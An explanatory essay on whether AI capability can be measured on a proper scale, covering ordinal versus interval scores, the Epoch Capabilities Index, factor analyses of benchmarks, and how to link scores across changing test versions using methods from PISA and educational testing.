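A committee can't make capability a quantity by agreeing on how much each kind of task counts. Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, describes measurement as estimating the ratio of an amount of a quantitative attribute to a unit. Light fits this description, because two equal lamps give twice the light of one. It is much harder to say what half of GPT-5's capability would be. If capability doesn't come in amounts, fixing an exact constant would only make the scores look like measurements.

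### Order, steps and ratios

An ordinal scale gives only an order. In a survey example from *On Measurement Scales Neither Ordinal Nor Interval* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021), "strongly agree" ranks above "agree", which ranks above "neutral", but nobody knows whether the two gaps are equal. On an interval scale, such as Celsius, equal differences stand for equal amounts, so it makes sense to ask whether models gained more this year than last. A ratio scale also has a zero that isn't arbitrary, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

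Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, sorts AI measures by the changes that leave their meaning intact:

| Scale | Harmless changes to the numbers | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Rank on a leaderboard |
| Interval | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number | Capability score from item response theory |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Training time, energy use |

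Perrier calls the capability score "hypothetical", and much of the dispute is about whether any real score belongs in that row.

Scores from head-to-head matches have a better claim than most to measuring a single quantity. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) explains that strength in a Bradley-Terry model is a ratio scale, because a competitor with twice the strength has twice the odds of winning against any opponent. But the ratios are only ratios of winning odds. A model that beats another at coding 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000 to one, and few people would call it a thousand times better at coding.

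### Percentages without a unit

Each percentage point on a benchmark represents the same number of correct answers, but Lizka (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that percentages are an unreliable measure of how much the underlying ability has grown. Benchmark designers can stretch or compress any part of the scale through their choice of problems.

Suppose tests P and Q each have 100 problems, spread over ten levels of difficulty. P has 10 problems at each level, while Q has 10 across levels 1 to 3, 60 across levels 4 and 5, 20 across levels 6 to 8, and 10 across levels 9 and 10. Each model solves every problem up to some level and none above it.

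| | Highest level solved | Test P | Test Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model | 3 | 30% | 10% |
| 2025 model | 5 | 50% | 70% |
| 2026 model | 8 | 80% | 90% |

Both tests rank the models in the same order, but progress speeds up on P, from 20 points a year to 30, and slows down on Q, from 60 points a year to 20. The levels can't be used to determine whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, because someone also had to choose the boundaries between them.

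On FrontierMath, a benchmark of 300 hard mathematics problems, a gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems. Lizka points out that a new training method may have made the model better at mathematics in general, or the model may have learned one skill that let it solve 60 similar problems. Even the ranking of two models can be unclear. In December 2025, one Gemini 3 model seemed to solve about 40% of the ordinary problems and 20% of an extra-hard set, while another seemed to solve about 60% and 5%.

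### Where the index gets its steps

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem by estimating how hard each benchmark is. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150.

Lewis objects that the equal steps come from the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI assumes, not from the data. On that curve, going from 85% to 95% on a benchmark takes three times as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 60%. On a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the two gains are equal. Ho and colleagues found that both shapes fit about equally well, accounting for 86.4% and 86.8% of the variation in scores. With enough very high and very low scores, one could in principle tell which shape fits better, but those scores are the noisiest.

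Lewis grants that the choice of curve has little effect on the broad picture, since ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with the models' rank order. The choice matters more for comparing gaps between models. Ho and colleagues estimate the gap between an early GPT-3 model and GPT-4 at 0.61 raw units, and the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 at 0.99, although many people were more impressed by the first. They suggest that data on early models are too sparse, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the second gap less noticeable. Lewis gives the simpler explanation that nothing in the method guarantees that score gaps match anyone's sense of progress.

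METR's time horizon spaces capability gains differently again. When the ECI launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the horizon, so going from one hour to two adds about as many ECI points as going from eight hours to sixteen, although the second gain is eight times as large in hours. At most one of these scales can have equal steps in capability. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. If every extra minute were an equal gain in capability, that single update would be a greater advance than all previous progress combined. This seems absurd, which favours the ECI's scale, but the argument relies on intuition, and the GPT gaps show that intuition doesn't always favour the ECI.

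### A test of equal steps

Some quantities, unlike length, can't be measured by laying units end to end, so researchers have to test indirectly whether their steps are equal. One approach, additive conjoint measurement, examines how two factors jointly affect a result, such as an AI model's ability and a question's difficulty. In the strictest version, the Rasch model, replacing a weaker AI model with a stronger one must multiply the odds of success by the same factor on every question. If the change raises success on an easy question from 50% to 80%, the odds increase fourfold, so on a question where the weaker model succeeds 20% of the time, the stronger one must succeed 50% of the time.

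The ECI fails this version because its benchmarks have different slopes. With the published slopes, a 10-point gain multiplies the odds of success by 2.2 on WeirdML and by 8.2 on ARC-AGI.

A weaker version allows for different slopes but still requires that a model halfway between two others on one benchmark, measured by the logarithm of the odds, be halfway between them on every other benchmark. Scores that Epoch AI published in autumn 2025 allow a rough check. The table shows each model's position on a scale from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0%) to GPT-5 (100%) on two mathematics benchmarks and on the index.

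| | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 44% | 56% | 12% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 76% | 41% |
| o3 | 67% | 52% | 48% |
| Grok 4 | 67% | 60% | 64% |

The two mathematics benchmarks differ by 7 to 16 percentage points. Chance could explain much of that, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only about nine FrontierMath problems. On both benchmarks, o3-mini was about halfway to GPT-5, but on the index it was only an eighth of the way. This is probably because o3-mini was better at mathematics than at other things, so its position depends on which tests are included.

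A score that passed such a test would still not measure capability. Lewis writes that a strict Rasch scale would be "the right ruler for the wrong thing", because its steps would be equal in the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly. If the scale's builder kept only the benchmarks that fit the Rasch model, that selection would also ensure that the scale passed. Lewis thinks no current AI scale has equal steps in capability itself.

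Lewis relays a further puzzle from Michell. If every question had a sharp threshold, so that all models above it succeeded and all models below it failed, the results would rank the models but not measure the distances between them. The equal steps of a Rasch scale therefore depend on models answering inconsistently.

### How much one number explains

The index also relies on the assumption that a single number can describe a model. On average, that number accounts for 71% of the variation in results on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models and finds a median correlation of 0.73. The median is nearly as high for pairs from different fields (0.68) as for pairs from the same field (0.79).

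Two studies looked for a common dimension in benchmark scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains. It covered benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and replaced missing scores with estimates from similar models. The first component captured about half the variance, and all its main weights were positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

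A dominant dimension may reflect something other than ability, however. Among children aged 4 to 14, a single factor would explain most of the differences in height, vocabulary and running speed, but that factor would mainly be age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the main factor on a public leaderboard similarly appeared to stand for the models' size. An alternative statistical model, in which size influences several capabilities and these influence the scores, fitted the data better and had no dominant factor. Epoch AI likewise warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which inflates the correlations between benchmarks.

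The second component in Epoch AI's analysis was only borderline distinguishable from noise, but it had a recognisable pattern, with positive weight on benchmarks where models work as agents and negative weight on video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the component's name, "Claudiness". Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that benchmark scores rise together because developers work on many skills at once, rather than because one underlying ability drives them all. If so, a developer that changed its priorities could stop the scores from rising together, and the index would then summarise them less well.

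More dimensions appear with a wider set of tasks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found several stable skills, such as general language understanding and handling long documents.

### Adding people to the scale

A single ability score can't place people on the same scale as the models, because which group does better depends on the test. Most people get nearly everything right on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles and do little better than chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

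A Bayesian extension of the ECI, completed in late August 2026, therefore estimates four abilities for every test-taker, including nine human groups that range from average people to committees of experts. The abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, and the method gives a range of plausible values for every estimate. The best models ranked above every human group in scientific knowledge, with probabilities of 0.85 to 0.95, but below the experts on abstract puzzles. The extension also predicted left-out scores better than a version with a single ability did, by about 1,000 points on a logarithmic scale, with an uncertainty of 33.

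The evidence for exactly four abilities is weaker. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes, so the builders required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill and favored placing each new model above its predecessor. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. No leading model had a score on the tests that define the fourth axis.

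A single axis therefore summarizes language models released over several years fairly well, but it works poorly when people are included. Lewis attributes this to the shared design within each group, which gives human brains one common axis and language models a different one.

A single AI unit could cover several dimensions, because a committee could weight coding, mathematics and vision as V(λ) weights wavelengths. But the watts at each wavelength are amounts that can be added, and nobody has shown that benchmark scores can be added in the same way. Unequal steps in benchmark scores are therefore a more serious obstacle to an AI unit than the number of dimensions.

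### Theory first, or thermometers first?

Perrier wants a formal theory of AI measurement to settle these questions. Researchers would start from a relation such as "is at least as capable as" and check whether it satisfies rules such as transitivity, which means that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C. Theorems would then determine which type of scale, if any, the relation supports.

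The relation can fail even this simple rule. Suppose one model counts as more capable than another if it wins on more benchmarks.

| Benchmark | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Mathematics | B | C | A |
| Vision | C | A | B |

If model A beats model B on two out of three benchmarks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, then no set of single scores can represent which model wins on most benchmarks. Perrier accepts that a single linear scale for capability might not exist, and thinks that proving this would also be useful. But the paper proposes a research programme and doesn't report testing for such a scale on real models.

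The history of temperature suggests that people can develop a scale before they have a theory of what it measures. *Inventing Temperature*, NYU lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of the same name, quotes Edmond Halley's 1693 complaint that makers marked their thermometers "by Standards kept by each particular Workman". Fixed points such as the boiling point of water offered a common reference, but checking that water always boils at the same temperature required a reliable thermometer, which required fixed points.

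Two fixed points didn't settle the steps between them either. The NYU notes compare three thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The ECI's two anchors have the same limitation. They determine where 130 and 150 lie, but not whether 140 is really halfway.

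In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to judge thermometers without a theory of heat. He reasoned that thermometers of a good type should at least agree with one another, so he built several of each type and compared them. Mercury thermometers made of different glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature by the heat that an ideal engine takes in and gives off, and air thermometers turned out to follow his definition well. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Researchers start from an imperfect position and use their results to correct it, as The HPS Podcast explains.

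AI evaluators can copy Regnault's method. Ho and colleagues refitted their scale 100 times, each time leaving out some benchmarks at random. The median estimate of the leading models' rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The scale therefore gives fairly consistent estimates of the pace of progress. But every refit used the same S-shaped curve, so any distortion caused by the curve would appear in all of them.

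Lewis doubts that AI will be as easy to measure as temperature. Most liquids expand almost evenly as they warm, whereas AI progress looks like a straight line on one scale and an exponential curve on another. AI also has few fixed points, and test-makers choose new questions with the latest models in mind. Ho and colleagues found that progress nearly doubled in speed from April 2024. Lewis observes that benchmarks released since 2024 separate models about one and a half times as sharply as older ones, and that many test the step-by-step reasoning at which new models excel. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from the tests. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the fit may have correctly allowed for the sharper benchmarks.

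### Fixing something narrower

An evaluator can also fix a unit for something narrower than general capability. Lizka is more willing to trust measures with natural units, such as how much faster people work with AI help or how much profit an AI agent makes. Lewis thinks economic measures are probably the least bad summary of AI progress, because a price measures what an improvement is worth to someone, even if it doesn't measure how much more capable the model is. Another candidate is bits per byte on an agreed text, which is already a ratio scale.

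The check on equal steps also suggests that a narrower scale might be more consistent. o3-mini's positions on two mathematics benchmarks differed by 12 percentage points, while its position on the general index was more than 30 points below either. A unit for competition mathematics could use a fixed bank of problems. Its builders would still have to show that the spacing between models stays the same when the problems change, but they could test that without first deciding how much weight to give mathematics relative to coding or vision.

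A high score on a narrow unit, such as one for mathematics, doesn't show whether a model can run a laboratory or manage a budget. Photometrists accepted a similar limit with the lumen, which doesn't always match how bright a light looks but still lets manufacturers compare lamps.

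## How can old scores stay comparable when the definition changes?

Even a narrow unit, such as one for competition mathematics, would need new problems every year or two, because models would solve or memorise the old ones. The same model gets a different score on new problems. Photometrists could convert easily in 1948 because they could measure the same lamp in both the old and new units. AI evaluators can do something similar by running the same models on two versions of a test. Educational testers call this linking, and have long experience of it because they regularly have to write new versions of the same exam.

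### Shared test-takers and shared questions

*Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) describes the main ways to collect data for linking two versions of a test. In the simplest, one group takes both versions. People get tired and learn from the first test, so testers may have half the group take the versions in the opposite order. This design suits AI models better than people, because a model normally starts each test with no memory of the last one, so the order doesn't matter.

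Testers can also give each version to a different group and include the same block of questions in both. Suppose 2025 models average 60% on the old version and 2026 models average the same on the new one. On the shared questions, the 2025 models average 55% and the 2026 models 75%. The newer models are stronger, so the rest of the new version must be harder. Without the shared questions, the equal averages would suggest that the models had not improved.

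If shared questions leaked and half of that 20-point gain came from memorised answers, the evaluator would overestimate how hard the new questions are and give too high a score to every later model that solved them. Evaluators therefore have to keep shared questions secret and drop any that leak.

A third design gives each version to a random sample of the same population, which works for a million pupils but not for a few dozen AI models.

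Whichever design evaluators use, it helps to run both versions side by side for a few months. Every model released in that period gets two scores, which adds evidence about how the versions relate.

### Converting a score

The mean-and-spread method assumes that a model's position relative to the shared models stays the same. A model that was one standard deviation above their average on the old version should be one standard deviation above their average on the new one:

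converted score = new mean + (new spread / old spread) × (old score − old mean)

In this example with invented scores, five models have taken both versions.

| | Old version | New version | Score from the line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 28% | 27% | +1 |
| Model B | 50% | 34% | 36% | −2 |
| Model C | 60% | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Model D | 70% | 57% | 54% | +3 |
| Model E | 80% | 61% | 63% | −2 |

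The average is 60 on the old version and 45 on the new one. The standard deviations are 14.1 and 12.7, a ratio of 0.9, so

converted score = 45 + 0.9 × (old score − 60)

Model F scored 66% on the old version before its developer withdrew it. Its converted score is 45 + 0.9 × 6, or 50.4%.

An ordinary regression line, which predicts the new score from the old one, would have almost the same slope here, 0.89. But a second regression, from new to old, doesn't exactly undo the first. The first turns model E's 80% into 62.8%, and the second turns that back into 79.6%. This gap grows when the two versions agree less closely. The mean-and-spread line gives the same correspondence in both directions.

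The line is reliable only within the range of the shared models' scores. It would convert an old score of 0% to −9% and a perfect old score to 81%, although a model that answered every old question correctly might score 95% on the new version. In the other direction, 90% on the new version would become 110% on the old. Evaluators can avoid impossible values by using item response theory to convert percentages to ability estimates and fitting the line to those, but this can't recover how far a model was above the old test's ceiling.

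### How wrong the conversion can be

The five models' scores are typically about 2.4 points off the line. Model F's score is uncertain for two reasons. The line rests on only five models, so it could be too high or too low by about 1.1 points near the middle. Model F could also differ from the line, as models B and D do. Together these give a standard error of about 2.7 points, so F's 50.4% is compatible with anything from the mid-forties to the mid-fifties.

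Using more shared models would reduce the uncertainty in the line's position, to about 0.6 points with sixteen models and the same scatter. Individual models would still scatter around the line, because two versions with different questions never suit exactly the same models.

Converted scores also depend on which shared models are used. Leaving out model D lowers F's converted score from 50.4% to 49.2%. If all the shared models came from one developer whose models happened to be good at the new questions, the line would be too high for other developers' models.

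An error in the line's position moves all converted scores together, so testers treat it separately and call it linking error. Martin, Mullis and colleagues studied this error for two international school tests and trace it to changes in the pool of questions and in how the remaining questions function.

### PISA's published errors

Since 2000, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has had to link results from different rounds of PISA, its test of 15-year-olds. According to the OECD's *The construction of reporting scales and of indices*, each subject's scale was set in the first round that focused on that subject. The average score of students across OECD countries in that round became 500 points, and the standard deviation became 100. Later averages can rise or fall because the scale stays fixed to that first round's results.

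PISA reuses questions to keep its scale comparable between rounds. In mathematics, 74 of the 234 questions for the 2022 round came from earlier rounds. PISA's statisticians first held the old questions at their 2018 difficulties and estimated the difficulties of the new ones relative to them. Where students' answers no longer fitted an old question's difficulty, the statisticians let that value change.

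To find the linking error, they recalculate the results of an earlier round on the latest scale and compare each country's new average with the one first published. Countries' averages move by different amounts, and the spread of those movements gives the error. OECD's *Comparing reading, mathematics and science performance across PISA cycles* (2019) gives these errors, in score points, for comparisons with 2018:

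| Earlier round | Reading | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 4.04 | – | – |
| 2003 | 7.77 | 2.80 | – |
| 2006 | 5.24 | 3.18 | 3.47 |
| 2009 | 3.52 | 3.54 | 3.59 |
| 2012 | 3.74 | 3.34 | 4.01 |
| 2015 | 3.93 | 2.33 | 1.51 |

The errors can be larger even when less time separates the tests. Reading results from 2003 are harder to compare with those from 2018 than the 2000 results are, probably because reading was a minor subject in 2003 and had far fewer questions.

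The linking error enters the uncertainty of a change between two rounds like this:

standard error of change = √(error in first average² + error in second average² + linking error²)

Suppose a country's reading average rose by 8 points between 2015 and 2018, and each average has a sampling error of 2.5 points. Without the linking error, the standard error of the change is 3.5 points, and the rise looks real. Including the linking error of 3.93 points increases the standard error to 5.3 points, and a rise of 8 could easily be chance. Larger changes can still be distinguished from chance. The OECD reports that average reading scores fell by 28 points between 2015 and 2025, which is three and a half times the largest error in the table.

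Linking error cancels when both sides of a comparison share it. If the 2018 scale sits 4 points too high, girls' and boys' scores are both 4 points too high, and the gap between them is unaffected. Similarly, an AI evaluator needs to account for linking error when measuring how much models have improved since the old version of a test, but not when comparing two models scored on the new version.

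PISA, unlike most AI leaderboards, also leaves published results alone. In 2015 it moved to computers and stopped counting questions that students didn't reach as wrong answers. The OECD explains that it didn't re-estimate past results with the new methods. Instead, it added uncertainty to comparisons between results from before and after the change. The size of that uncertainty, called the linking error, also depends on how it is calculated. PISA changed the formula in 2015, and Robitzsch and Lüdtke point out in *An Examination of the Linking Error Currently Used in PISA* that the new figure reflects different uncertainties from the old one.

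### Errors over a chain of versions

A scale that changes often may have to pass through several links to connect an old score with a new one. If the errors are independent, their squares add. Five links with an error of 1 point each give

√(1² + 1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.2 points

Errors that all go in the same direction add up to 5 points instead. That could happen if some answers leaked before every changeover, since each link would then overestimate the difficulty of the next version.

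AI scales can go through five versions quickly. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index in August, with new models as graders, and reported that this raised scores slightly. By early December the index was at version 5.0.2.

An evaluator can avoid the chain by linking the first and sixth versions directly, either by running a few of the original models on the sixth version or by keeping some of the original questions in it. This direct link replaces five comparisons with one. Its error may be larger than 1 point, because few models or questions last that long, but it provides a check on the chain. If the two results differ by 6 points when the chain's error should be about 2, at least one of the links is wrong.

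### Recalculating the past

Linking is unnecessary when an evaluator has kept enough of the original data to apply the new definition to it. Arena did this in autumn 2026 for two scores on its leaderboard for AI agents. The first was Steerability, which had measured only whether a model fixed a mistake immediately after a user corrected it. Models earned nothing for getting things right the first time, and those that made more mistakes had more chances to score. Since 30 September the score has covered every turn that Arena can judge.

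No formula could have converted the old Steerability scores to the new definition, because the old scores don't show how many mistakes each model made. Suppose model G makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 16 of them when corrected, while model H makes 4 and fixes 3. Under the old definition, G scores 80% and H scores 75%. If the new score were the share of turns without a mistake, G would get 80% and H would get 96%. However, Arena has the original sessions and said it would publish recalculated scores. It made the same promise on 12 October for Bash Recovery, and it renamed that score Bash Reliability, which makes the old and new scores harder to confuse.

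Epoch AI recalculates every score whenever it refits its Capabilities Index, and aims to hold its two anchors at 130 and 150 as it adds benchmarks. It also keeps old benchmarks such as GSM8K and WinoGrande in the data. This in effect links all the versions at once instead of chaining each one to the version before it, but old scores change with each refit. Readers could still use an old chart if Epoch AI numbered each fit and kept them all available.

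Fixing two models' scores at 130 and 150 also doesn't make one organisation's scores comparable with another's. OpenAI's o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's internal index, AECI, and 147.1 on Epoch AI's index, but the organisations fit their indexes to different collections of results. The difference of about 2 points can't be interpreted until someone links the indexes through a good number of models that both have scored.

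### Declaring a break

Artificial Analysis often starts a new series instead. Harvey LAB-AA tests AI agents on legal work, such as reviewing a company's contracts before an acquisition. In the original version, an agent passed a task if its work met every criterion on a checklist. Claude Fable 5 led at launch with 14.2%. Version 1.1 has revised tasks and criteria, new judges and a check for hallucinations, meaning claims that the source documents don't support. A serious hallucination reduces the task's score to zero. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scores 7.2%.

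Someone who put the two numbers on one chart would conclude that Anthropic's models had become half as good at legal work. Hallucinations could explain much of the drop, since Fable 5.2 meets 91% of the individual criteria but averages 0.75 serious hallucinations per task. But the tasks and judges changed at the same time, so the published scores don't show how much of the drop hallucinations caused. Artificial Analysis says that scores are not comparable across versions, and the original launch article now carries a similar warning. That is the right decision because the new score penalises hallucinations and the old one did not.

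A complete break between old and new scores is harder to justify when part of the test stays the same. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes how the company cut its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience, from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed questions that had become too easy and 600 that it had published, corrected faulty ones and added new ones. The company correctly warns that the totals aren't directly comparable, but with a record of each model's answer to each question, it could compare old and new models on the unchanged questions.

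Even then, an evaluator's choice of which questions to keep can distort the comparison. Artificial Analysis uses a hard subset of the 70 physics problems in CritPt v2. It dropped the 30 problems that seven leading models had each solved in all five attempts, and kept the other 40. The conversion from full-set scores to subset scores is exact for those seven models but can fail for others. If one of the seven averages 42 solved problems out of 70, or 60%, it must average 12 out of the remaining 40, or 30%. Suppose a weaker model solves 24 of the easy problems and the same 12 hard ones, which gives it 51% on the full set. The conversion would predict a subset score of 15%, but the model's actual score is 30%.

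Scores can stop being comparable without any announcement, even when the benchmark keeps the same name. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Claude 4 on all 500, while OpenAI used 477. A model that solves 70% of 477 tasks could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full 500, depending on how many of the other 23 it solves.

In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template or the output length limit, was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.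 A series that combines different organisations' reports may therefore contain breaks that nobody can detect.

### Why the overlap can't wait

An overlap run needs the old models, both sets of questions and both ways of marking at the same time, and any of these can disappear. For example, developers withdraw hosted models, as METR found when it revised its tasks, and nobody can then score those models on the new version to compare with their old scores.

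Developers also withdraw models that serve as judges. Artificial Analysis still grades HealthBench, a set of health conversations, with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. If OpenAI withdraws that model, new answers will need a different judge. An evaluator who has stored the old answers can at least have the new judge grade them and see how much the scores shift. Stored answers from a withdrawn model don't help with new questions, because that model never answered them.

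Linking old and new scores on a private test depends on the test's owner. Harvey's 120 tasks are private, so outsiders can't run an old model on them or repeat version 1.0 to find out why scores changed. If the owner deletes the old version or stops paying for runs, nobody can link that version to later ones.

Routine maintenance can also remove the chance to compare old and new systems. According to Android Developers' *Changelog* (2026), Android Bench, which tests AI models on Android programming, moved to new testing software on 8 July and archived six older models the same day. Running those six on both systems before archiving them could have shown how much the software affected scores.

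### A changeover procedure

An evaluator that expects to change its test could proceed as follows.

1. **Store the work as well as the score.** For every run, keep the model's dated version, the prompts, the software and its settings, the full answers, the mark for each question and the name of the judge. For agents, keep the finished files too. Terminal-Bench 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 and changes only the programs that check them, so an evaluator with the finished work could mark it again without running any model.

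2. **Choose the linking models early.** Fifteen or twenty would be a reasonable number, from several developers and from the bottom of the scale to the top. Some should be open-weight models, which the evaluator can still run years later. The evaluator should test the hosted ones on the new version as soon as it is ready, before their developers withdraw them.

3. **Change one thing at a time.** First have the new judge mark stored answers to the old questions. Then run the linking models on the new questions with the new judge. If the average goes from 60% to 63% and then to 45%, the judge added 3 points and the questions took away 18. A single run that changed both would show only a drop of 15.

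4. **Run both versions for a few months.** Test every important new model on each. Publish both scores, with the version number attached to each of them, so that readers can see the relation for themselves. Hold back a few of these models when fitting the line and use them to test it.

5. **Publish the conversion with its errors.** That means the formula, the list of linking models, the linking error and the typical miss for a single model. In the worked example those last two were 1.1 and 2.4 points. The evaluator should mark converted scores as converted, keep the originals next to them, and leave out any model outside the range of the linking models. For a chain of versions, it should publish the accumulated error as well.

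6. **Decide in advance when to break the series.** The evaluator should write down the rule before seeing the results, because afterwards it will be tempting to keep whichever trend looks better. A break is necessary if the new version rewards something that the old one ignored, if the linking models change order by more than repeated runs can explain, or if the typical miss is as large as the differences that readers care about. With a miss of 2.4 points, converted scores could show progress of 20 points over two years but couldn't rank two models a point apart. After a break, the new series should get a new name and a separate chart, and the old one should stay online with its last date.
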